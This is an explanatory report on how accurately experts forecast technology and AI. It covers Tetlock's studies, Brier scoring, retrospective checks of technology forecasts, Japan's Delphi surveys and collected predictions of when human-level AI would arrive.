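# How accurately experts foresee the course and the methods of AI

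## What an AI forecast claims and how it is scored

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and enough of the predicted dates have now passed for others to check them. Checking is hard, partly because one statement usually contains several forecasts.

An AI forecast can contain a result, a date, a mechanism and an effect, as in this invented example: "By 2030 a machine will translate novels as well as a professional, using hand-written grammar, and half of translators will change jobs." The result is the capability or state of affairs that the forecaster expects AI to reach, here translating novels as well as a professional. The date is 2030. The mechanism is the technical method or causal route to the result, here grammar rules that linguists write by hand. The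 effect is what the result does to the world, here half of translators changing jobs.

Suppose that in 2030 readers in blind tests cannot tell the machine's translations of novels from a professional's. The machine learned from a large amount of existing text, without hand-written grammar. Most translators still work as translators, though they spend their days correcting drafts. The forecaster got the result and the date right but the method and the effect wrong. Other combinations are also possible. Linguists might achieve the result with hand-written grammar in 2041, in which case the forecaster would be right about the method but eleven years off on the date. Or half of translators might leave by 2030 because publishers accept a machine much worse than a professional, in which case the forecaster would be right about the effect but wrong about the result.

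The question "was the forecast right?" has four answers, and which one matters depends on who is asking. A student considering a career in translation needs the forecast to be right about the effect, while the head of a laboratory choosing between hiring linguists and buying computers needs it to be right about the mechanism.

### Experts and superforecasters

A domain expert is someone who works on the subject of the forecast, which for AI usually means an AI researcher, but the boundary is loose. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) would have preferred a test like a medical board exam, but settled for postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and a sense that the topic was central to one's professional identity. By that rule, an AI researcher is an expert on the first half of the novels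 forecast but quite possibly not on the half about translators' jobs.

The best-known test of expert forecasting is a study of political predictions by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at Berkeley, who began collecting them in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the number above 82,000, probably because it counts each question's three possible answers separately. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, a typical participant had a doctorate and twelve years' experience, and divided ten points among outcomes such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its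 position at the next election.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a mechanical rule that predicted more of the same. Experts were barely more accurate within their own fields. Style of thought did separate better forecasters from worse. Tetlock used the name "hedgehogs" for people who confidently applied a single big idea to everything. The people he called "foxes" drew on many sources, often said "however", and were more accurate. Collins reports that when events went against them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59 per cent as far as they should have under the laws of probability, and hedgehogs 19 per cent.

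Tetlock has spent years denying that experts are useless, the conclusion many readers drew. Collins notes that hardly anyone repeats the finding that Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts on the same kind of test. He also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the format made random guessing look better than it was. The options did not include absurd outcomes such as economic growth of a million per cent, so the experts got no credit for knowing that these would not happen.

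Some later results favour the experts more. Some of Tetlock's questions ran for 25 years, until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how well people had distinguished the countries that would openly acquire nuclear weapons from those that would not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Specialists had no such advantage on changes to national borders, where both groups' scores fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25. The nuclear result is a success for expertise, but it rests on only three countries that acquired the weapons (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and the specialists had given a 52 per cent chance to Iran, which had not done so by 2022.

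The political scientist Daniel Treisman, commenting on the study, proposed that expertise helped with nuclear weapons and not borders because it is useful where causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that anyone can see them. It is unsettled where AI falls on that scale. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts, a group that studies AI timelines, thought that AI shares several features with the fields where experts predict badly, but added that it had not looked into the matter in depth.

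This report also refers often to superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-range questions. The term comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers put probabilities on more than 500 political and economic events. Each year the organisers named the top 2 per cent superforecasters. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) reports that about 70 per cent kept their place the following year, too many for luck alone to explain, so the skill is real. But most of the questions looked only one to six months ahead, as *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) points out. Later tournaments have tested whether the skill carries over to AI.

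### Putting a number on accuracy

When a forecast comes with a probability, a scorer can grade it. The usual grade is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write p for the stated probability, and o for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

score = (p − o)²

Suppose the machine translates novels to a professional standard by 2030. A forecaster who had said 10 per cent scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, one who had said 50 per cent scores 0.25, and one who had said 90 per cent scores 0.01. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. If the machine had fallen short, the forecaster who said 90 per cent would have scored 0.81. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

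Because the error is squared, forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70 per cent chance and reports 70, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100 per cent would raise it to 0.30, and reporting 50 would raise it to 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on her report, and the second is zero only when she reports what she believes.

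Studies use different versions of the Brier score, so their figures can't always be compared directly. Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so on a yes-or-no question it gives double the score of the formula above. A forecaster who says 80 per cent and is right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.16 by that formula and 0.32 by the original version, which Kokotajlo's account of the tournament uses. Even a specialist paper, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), defines the doubled version and then prints worked examples with totals half the size they should be.

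Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. Tetlock's experts were overconfident. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that events they gave an 85 per cent chance happened roughly 65 or 70 per cent of the time. Weather forecasters, who get clear and quick feedback, are among the best-calibrated professionals studied. But calibration does not take much knowledge. Anyone can be perfectly calibrated about coin flips by saying 50 per cent every time, so Tetlock also graded his experts on discrimination, which is how far they gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not.

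A forecaster's score should be compared with that of a baseline, a simple rule such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues" that a forecaster ought to beat. Suppose a forecaster averages 0.05 on a hundred questions about rare events, five of which come true. That score is much better than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time, but slightly worse than the 0.0475 from answering 5 per cent every time. Tetlock could make this kind of comparison because he had designed his questions for it. Most people who publish long-range forecasts provide nothing to compare them with, which is one of Muehlhauser's main complaints.

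Aggregation means combining many forecasts into one, usually by taking the average or the median. It works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one person says 90 per cent and another 30, and the event happens, they score 0.01 and 0.49, an average of 0.25, while their average forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16. In Tetlock's data the average hedgehog forecast beat 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs. The Good Judgment Project also pushed its averages towards 0 or 100 per cent, reasoning that five advisers who each reach 70 per cent from different kinds of evidence together know more than any one of them does. Its statisticians would raise such a forecast to roughly 85 per cent. Tetlock says that this helped win the tournament but "did occasionally crash and burn". The reasoning also depends on the advisers having different evidence, so it is much weaker if they have all read the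 same paper.

### Scoring forecasts after the event

All of this assumes a clear question, a stated probability and a known answer, and old forecasts seldom have all three. Muehlhauser, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He collected some past forecasting exercises, intending to grade them himself, but soon decided that the results would not justify the effort.

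Forecasts were hard to score in large part because of their wording. A 1980 forecast that the world would hold 6.35 billion people in 2000 can be checked against the actual population. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to check, because it is unclear whether a program would count if it did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. Words for probability are just as vague. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought that the planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30 per cent chance of success, and told President Kennedy that it had a "fair chance". Mellers and colleagues write that he seems to have thought the odds were better than that.

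A forecast that seemed clear when it was made can still need interpreting later. Forecasting researchers want questions to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to answer them without asking what they meant. Tetlock's team acknowledged that its questions sometimes failed this test, for instance over whether a country must formally declare its bomb to count as a nuclear power, and recalculated the scores under other readings. In the novels forecast, "as well as a professional" leaves open which professional, which novels and which judges. If people settle those points in 2030, when they already know what the machine can do, they can choose definitions that make the forecast right or wrong.

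Forecasts about AI in general are very hard to compare when forecasters define the same milestone differently. AI Impacts cites two researchers who answered the same interviewer's question about when AI would be roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took it to mean AI that follows roughly the same principles of information processing as people do, while Nils Nilsson took it to mean AI able to do around 80 per cent of human jobs. Averaging their years would combine a forecast about how AI works with a forecast about what it can do.

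Experts may misjudge their own forecasts when they grade them from memory. Tetlock compared experts' recollections with written records and found that many remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had. His research was prompted by a similar episode in the mid-1980s, when neither American liberals nor conservatives foresaw how radical Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union would be, yet both later explained why events had proved them right. This evidence is about politics, but AI researchers reviewing their own old predictions are probably prone to the same bias.

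The predictions people remember are also a poor sample of the ones people made. People cite a few successes or a few failures, depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works. In AI, a less obvious problem is that predictions of something soon are more likely to be published than predictions of something remote, and that optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts guessed that the publication bias shifts the typical published date by less than a decade. Tetlock avoided the sampling problem by writing the questions himself, but as *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* points out, this meant he never examined the forecasts that his analysts actually published.

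Some forecasts are not due yet. Tetlock's longest-range questions, on nuclear war, run until 2097. Scoring forecasts early can mislead. A forecast that something will happen by 2060 can come true in any year before then, but it cannot fail until 2060, so anyone who grades only the 2060 forecasts that already have a definite answer will find only successes. Collections of single predicted years are biased the other way, toward failures, because people who named the nearest years can be proved wrong first, while those who said 2060 have not yet been tested.

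Despite these obstacles, people have scored some AI forecasts, nearly all of them about results and dates rather than mechanisms. The Brier score can also grade forecasts about mechanisms. A tournament organiser could ask today for the probability that the first machine to translate novels professionally will rely on hand-written grammar, and grade the answers like any others. But the organiser would have to list the candidate methods in advance, and a method that nobody has thought of could appear only as "other".

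Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that a forecaster can be accurate with a bad theory, "right for the wrong reasons", or can miss while understanding the underlying causes, and that tournaments usually reward only accuracy. Among other things, they suggest "conditional trees", which break a distant outcome into a chain of nearer events that someone can check. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, have since tried the method on the debate about AI risk. It makes people spell out a causal route, but the steps in Karger and colleagues' example are an AI's score on a programming test, the growth of the world economy and an AI catastrophe. These are all results or effects of AI, and none of the steps covers how anyone builds it.

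## How well past forecasts of other technologies did

People have been forecasting other technologies for much longer than AI, and a few researchers have checked how those forecasts turned out. Their results are the closest thing to a baseline for judging AI forecasters. Published success rates range from below 10 per cent to nearly 90 per cent, and much of that spread probably comes from differences in how researchers graded the forecasts.

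### Expertise, subject and distance in time

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Tetlock's result for political experts was similar, but people in Wise's sample chose what to predict, and the experts may have picked harder things.

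Wise also found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. In the example of the machine that translates novels, the forecaster's prediction about the machine would deserve more trust than the one about translators' jobs. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more or less accurate than predictions of change.

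A better-known set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. A biographer of Kahn, quoted by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), considered it "the fundamental text" of futurology. The book lists a hundred technical innovations "very likely" to arrive in the last third of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists grade the list, and it judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" means about 80 or 90 per cent, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

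The forecasters were not overconfident in every field, though. Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields, including health, defence, aerospace and the environment. About 80 per cent were right in computers and communication, and below 50 per cent in every other field. He argues that forecasters did better there because computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper, anyone could see this in 1967, and the trend continued.

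Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. At the US Army Research Laboratory, they collected publications from the 1990s that described warfare around 2020: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, the findings of an Army study project and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. They took 81 statements from these, such as that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists, all with doctorates, graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A statement counted as entirely true if at least one technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. The system did not have to be widely adopted.

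The average grade was 0.76. Statements about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, and statements about physical things such as weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Statements about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons that fire at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap this large between information and physical technologies would rarely arise by chance, but they call the reasons for it "far from obvious".

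AI is an information technology, so these results are mildly encouraging for AI forecasters. But if Albright's explanation is right, the advantage comes from extending a steady trend, so AI forecasters have it only where someone has measured one. A forecast of computer speed meets that condition much more easily than a forecast of when machines will reason like people.

Accuracy also depends on how far ahead the forecaster looks. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon (the number of years between the forecast and the predicted date) had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Kott and Perconti give the study's success rates as about 38 or 39 per cent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 per cent for those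 eleven years or more ahead.

Fye's team counted a forecast as a success if its predicted year was off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 could be up to three years early or late and still count, and one for 2010 could be up to six. Long-range forecasts therefore had more room for error in years, but they still failed more often.

Forecasts that extended a measured trend got the timing right more often than forecasts based on opinion, according to a 2012 report for the US Defense Department by Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors. This account of the report comes from New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

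### Japan's Delphi surveys

The longest unbroken series of expert technology forecasts comes from Japan, which has surveyed its scientists and engineers about the next thirty years roughly every five years since 1971. The surveys use the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes the procedure. The organisers give experts a list of topics, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine", and ask when each will happen and how important it is. They then repeat the questionnaire with a summary of everyone's answers, so that the experts can revise their own. Some move towards the majority, so the answers converge. The published forecast is the median year from the final round.

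The method is meant to let experts learn from each other without the most outspoken one dominating. But their forecasts may converge without becoming more accurate, because people may move towards the majority when it is wrong. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that repeating the questions brought the predicted dates closer together, and that on about 20 per cent of topics it made the predicted date two or three years later.

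The first five surveys, from 1971 to 1992, each covered between 644 and 1,149 topics and drew between about 1,300 and 2,500 responses. Around 2009, twelve expert panels set up for the ninth survey graded these topics as fully realised, partially realised or not realised. About 70 per cent were fully or partially realised. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes a later check of 1,596 topics, nearly all from the sixth and seventh surveys. Researchers looked for press releases and news reports, sent questionnaires to experts about the doubtful cases, and had specialists in each field settle the rest. They also found that about 70 per cent of the topics were fully or partially realised.

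That sounds impressive for forecasts up to thirty years ahead, but it leans heavily on the word "partially". Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the grades that each survey's topics received about twenty years on:

- first survey: 28 per cent fully realised, 36 per cent partially
- second survey: 21 per cent fully, 63 per cent partially
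- third survey: 20 per cent fully, 51 per cent partially
- fourth survey: 16 per cent fully, 55 per cent partially
- fifth survey: 10 per cent fully, 58 per cent partially

The fifth survey's success rate is 68 per cent if partially realised topics count as successes, and 10 per cent if they don't. Some of those topics had been realised only to a small degree. For example, respondents expected AI technology that mimics the brain's thought process in 2017. The panel marked it as partially realised by the end of 2009, although few people at the time would have said that machines thought like brains.

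The falling share of full successes does not show that Japanese experts got worse at forecasting. Topics that respondents expected relatively soon made up 24 per cent of the first survey but under 2 per cent of the fifth, so the fifth was probably harder. More of the questions in later surveys were also about whether a technology would be widely used, which depends on society as well as engineering and is difficult to grade.

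A more serious problem is that the 70 per cent figure is almost no guide to timing. Yokoo explains that the panels did not compare predicted and actual years, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had happened. A technology that experts expected in 1987 and got in 2008 would count as a success. The forecast dates for some topics kept getting later. In the second survey, experts expected practical ways of preventing cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. In the fifth, they expected them by 2007 or 2011, and in the ninth they were still waiting for a drug that could do it.

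The first check of the 1971 survey was also flawed in how it selected topics. According to *The 5th Technology Forecast* by NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys, the graders selected 530 of the 644 topics and found 64 per cent fully or partially realised. They included topics whose predicted date had passed, but included those with later dates only if they had already come true. The topics with later dates could therefore raise the score but not lower it.

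Experts were sometimes much too cautious. The sixth survey asked when scientists would be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells, and the median answer was 2015. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after respondents had filled in the questionnaire. Yokoo considers this a typical weakness of Delphi, because the median hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming. The fifth survey placed 46 life-science topics after 2010, but the panels judged that 29 of them had already happened, at least in part, by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early.

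A simple success rate hides the fact that topics often failed because a different technology had done the job, especially in communications and electronics. Respondents to the fifth survey expected an international ISDN network, a digital service over telephone lines, to reach almost every country by 2004. They also expected car navigation with fibre-optic gyrocompasses to become common. The panels marked both as unrealised because of rival technologies. Countries still got connected and drivers still got navigation, so these forecasts went wrong in the mechanism they named. Topics that described only the service did better. Respondents to the first survey expected a worldwide network for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and the panels counted such network services as realised, although no early respondent had heard of the internet.

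### Expert estimates against trend lines

These checks don't compare experts with a simple rule, which might have done as well. Energy technology allows a direct comparison, because both expert cost forecasts and actual costs are on record. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) collected old expert estimates for six energy technologies and compared them with what two simple statistical models would have predicted from the data available at the time. They then checked both against actual costs in 2019.

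One of the models, Moore's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. (The name comes from the better-known regularity in computer chips.) The other, Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If x is the total number of units made so far, then

cost = a × x^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast cost falls. With b at 0.32, each doubling of production cuts the cost by about 20 per cent, and ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent. Neither model includes any information about how a solar panel works.

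The actual 2019 costs fell inside the models' predicted ranges more often than inside the experts', and the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs. But both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector, which neither the experts' forecasts nor the models' trend lines accounted for.

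The experts were probably also overconfident. When Meng's team collected forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier reviews also found that actual values fall outside experts' ranges too often.

This is good evidence for trend lines, with some limits. The six energy technologies are closer to one test than to six, because the same policies pushed down many of their costs in the same period. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from a co-author's institute, includes a similar warning from the researchers. A trend can also stop, and Gambhir (2021) mentions material shortages and basic physical limits on efficiency as things that might end a fall in cost.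 The forecaster also has to choose a model. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, shows that reasonable versions of Wright's law give materially different forecasts even with the same rate of learning.

Experts may still be useful, because they seem to be better at describing a current technology than at forecasting what it will cost in ten years. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from 2024 in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, but don't forecast costs. Researchers then use the ratings to pick a rate of cost reduction from the records of similar technologies. Applied to solar and wind power, the method gave cost ranges that overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. The method requires a set of similar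 technologies with known histories.

### Why the success rates cannot be compared

The success rates of Army forecasters (76 per cent), Kahn and Wiener (under 50) and the long-range forecasters in Fye's study (14) can't be compared directly, because the studies use different rules. Suppose that in 1996 someone forecast a robotic scout vehicle for 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Under Kott and Perconti's rule the forecast is entirely true, because the vehicle existed by 2020. Under Fye's rule it is a failure, because the allowed error is 30 per cent of the 24-year horizon, or about seven years, so the vehicle had to appear between 2013 and 2027.

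Even within one study, the success rate can vary a lot with the definition of success. Kott and Perconti's 0.76 becomes 81 per cent if every statement that is at least half true counts as a success, and 89 per cent if a statement only has to point to a field where research has advanced and continues. That last test is much easier than asking whether the predicted technology exists, but it may suit a research manager, who mainly wants to know where to invest. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) even argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate.

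Accuracy scores also depend on who does the grading. Hines, a futurist who sat on Albright's panel, reports that he and his colleagues were about 67 per cent accurate. He also reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed to have been exactly right 78 per cent of the time and wrong 3 per cent. Luu, a critic who graded several futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent. Kurzweil and Luu may have graded different predictions, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The Army scientists and the Japanese panels were more detached than a futurist grading himself, though in both cases an institution was checking the kind of forecast it relies on.

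The forecasts also differed in difficulty. Kahn and Wiener listed things they considered very likely, whereas the Japanese organisers deliberately included some long shots and sometimes listed technologies that ruled each other out. Kott and Perconti probably raised the score by dropping statements that were too vague to grade, but probably lowered it by deleting caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made" and by publishing in 2018, two years before the forecasts were due. Their list also contains two opposite forecasts, that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and that laser weapons would not be available on air or ground platforms.

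These success rates also don't account for what forecasters missed. Someone who correctly predicted ten minor weapons but overlooked the one that decided the next war would score 100 per cent. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, and note that it is common in the field.

Muehlhauser concluded in 2019 that the record of long-range forecasts is too poor to show whether such forecasting works. He described several faults and named the studies by Albright, Fye and Kott among those that have them. The faults include vague wording and missing baselines. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so their results are hard to judge. Being right half the time is excellent for someone who claimed 50 per cent confidence but terrible for someone who claimed 90. Forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since nobody had planned to check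 their forecasts. Japan's surveys are a partial exception, because the institute responsible for them has gone back to grade the old ones. Even precise forecasts were sometimes hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources researchers found for the true figure disagreed, and one of them started at age 15.

Muehlhauser also paid for a new study by members of Fye's team, this time only of long-range forecasts, and again found the results hard to learn from. One difficulty was that, in both studies, he was not convinced by how the researchers decided what a random guess about, say, satellite data rates would look like. The team's earlier conclusion that long-term forecasts did worse than random guessing depends on that decision.

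Comparisons within a single study are safer, because the same judges applied the same rule to both groups. Computing's advantage over other fields is therefore more believable than any of the percentages, especially as Albright and Kott found it in different forecasts with different judges. In Japan, too, information and communication technology had a high share of full successes, while transport and energy did badly. Muehlhauser's complaint still applies to explanations of this advantage, because nobody assigned forecasters to fields at random or measured how hard each forecast was at the start. People in computing may have forecast better, or they may have had easier questions.

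## Collected predictions of when human-level AI would arrive

Researchers can't yet check most predictions of when AI will match human intelligence, because the predicted dates haven't arrived, but they can compare the predictions with one another. If experts know something about the date, their predictions should roughly agree and should differ from those of people who know less. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for both signs in a collection of published predictions and reported finding neither, but one of those two results came from a spreadsheet error.

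### The 95 dated predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, the earliest from the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a time for the arrival of human-level AI, meaning a machine whose thinking is comparable to a person's.

The forecasters stated their predictions in many different ways, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, and the median expert's answer in a survey. Some forecasters gave a date only for something short of human-level AI, or for something well beyond it. Armstrong used those dates unchanged because there were few of them, split about evenly between the two kinds.

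These rules can move a prediction by decades. AI Impacts notes in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that "AI in about 100 years" and "AI within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but the midpoint rule can put them 50 years apart. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and statements about other things, and added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed, which left 65. It also tried a different rule, recording the first year in which each forecaster implied that AI was more likely than not. The median date moved from 2030 to 2037, so the typical date doesn't depend much on the rule.

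Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions clustered about 20 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39 per cent). Experts often disagreed with each other by fifty years, and graphs of the expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that experts added anything to estimates of when AI would arrive.

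A popular explanation for the clustering is that 20 years is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody can prove the forecaster wrong before retirement. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival explanation, the "Maes-Garreau law" that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the number of years until the predicted date.

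The clustering may not be a bias. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it has not arrived after n years is 0.97ⁿ, which falls to one half at about 23 years. That person would say "23 years" in both 1970 and 2010, without trying to protect a reputation. AI Impacts, in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, makes the general point that some reasonable beliefs about the date look the same after time has passed, but still counts the similarity of old and new predictions as weak evidence that forecasters aren't learning much from events.

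Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, mainly for lack of feedback. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI may never find out. Prediction is also difficult because AI may need what Armstrong and Sotala call insight as well as grind. Grind is hard work and money applied to a problem that people know how to solve, and managers can often estimate how long it will take. Insight is a new idea, and mathematicians seldom predict when someone will have the idea that solves a famous problem. Many forecasters in the collection argued that AI would arrive once computers reached some level, such as the brain's number of operations per second. They assumed that grind is enough, often without giving an argument for it.

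### The spreadsheet error

Katja Grace, who works on AI Impacts, noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. Eight columns of the spreadsheet recorded how each forecaster had arrived at the prediction, for instance by "causal model", "outside view" or "expert authority", and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read the "expert authority" column as a list of experts (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). That label was on 62 predictions and missing from 33, which are exactly the sizes of the expert and non-expert groups in their paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

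The label seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement, whether the forecaster's own or someone else's. An AI researcher who gave reasons would therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion would count as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, were in both groups.

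The mistake may not have moved many predictions into the wrong group. Grace saw only about ten obviously doubtful entries, though she thought another thirty were dubious for other reasons. But the comparison no longer says much about experts. Armstrong recounted the predictions using four groups, one of them for researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI):

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
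|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are tiny (the 13 per cent is probably one prediction out of eight), but they differ. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in predictions made since 2000. The median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else.

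So the claim that experts and non-experts make the same predictions does not hold. The difference is not evidence that experts are more accurate, because they may differ from other people in enthusiasm as well as knowledge. The original result would not have shown that experts were inaccurate either, since non-experts might have got their dates from experts.

The clustering is weaker but still present. All the groups except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though that range is wide and covers only about a third of the predictions. The disagreement among forecasters is undiminished. Human-level AI can first arrive only once, so if predictions are decades apart, many of them must be wrong by decades. AI Impacts notes that the median of all the predictions could still be informative.

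Armstrong and Sotala had also compared all the predictions with the 15 whose dates had already passed. The two sets looked alike, which they took as a sign that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts objects that predictions of a near date fail first, so the failed predictions would have shorter timelines on average than the full set even if forecasters had not changed. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By 2012, all three ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Since the failed predictions actually resembled the full set, forecasters probably have changed. But when AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 directly, it found them fairly similar, which is a better reason to worry about the newer ones.

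The claim about experts has been repeated since it was corrected. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, quote the finding that expert predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". They cite it as evidence that AGI forecasts are hard to assess, and do not mention the error there. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and human researchers checked the facts.

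### Who publishes a date

The people who publish predictions aren't a fair sample of the people who have opinions. The famous predictions from early AI research, for example, are very optimistic. According to *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected people to largely solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation".

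Their colleagues were much more cautious. *Michie Survey*, by AI Impacts, describes a 1972 poll, reported by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post Stuart Armstrong wrote on Sotala's behalf, gives their answers on when machines would reach the level of an adult human. Nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10 years, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50 years. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

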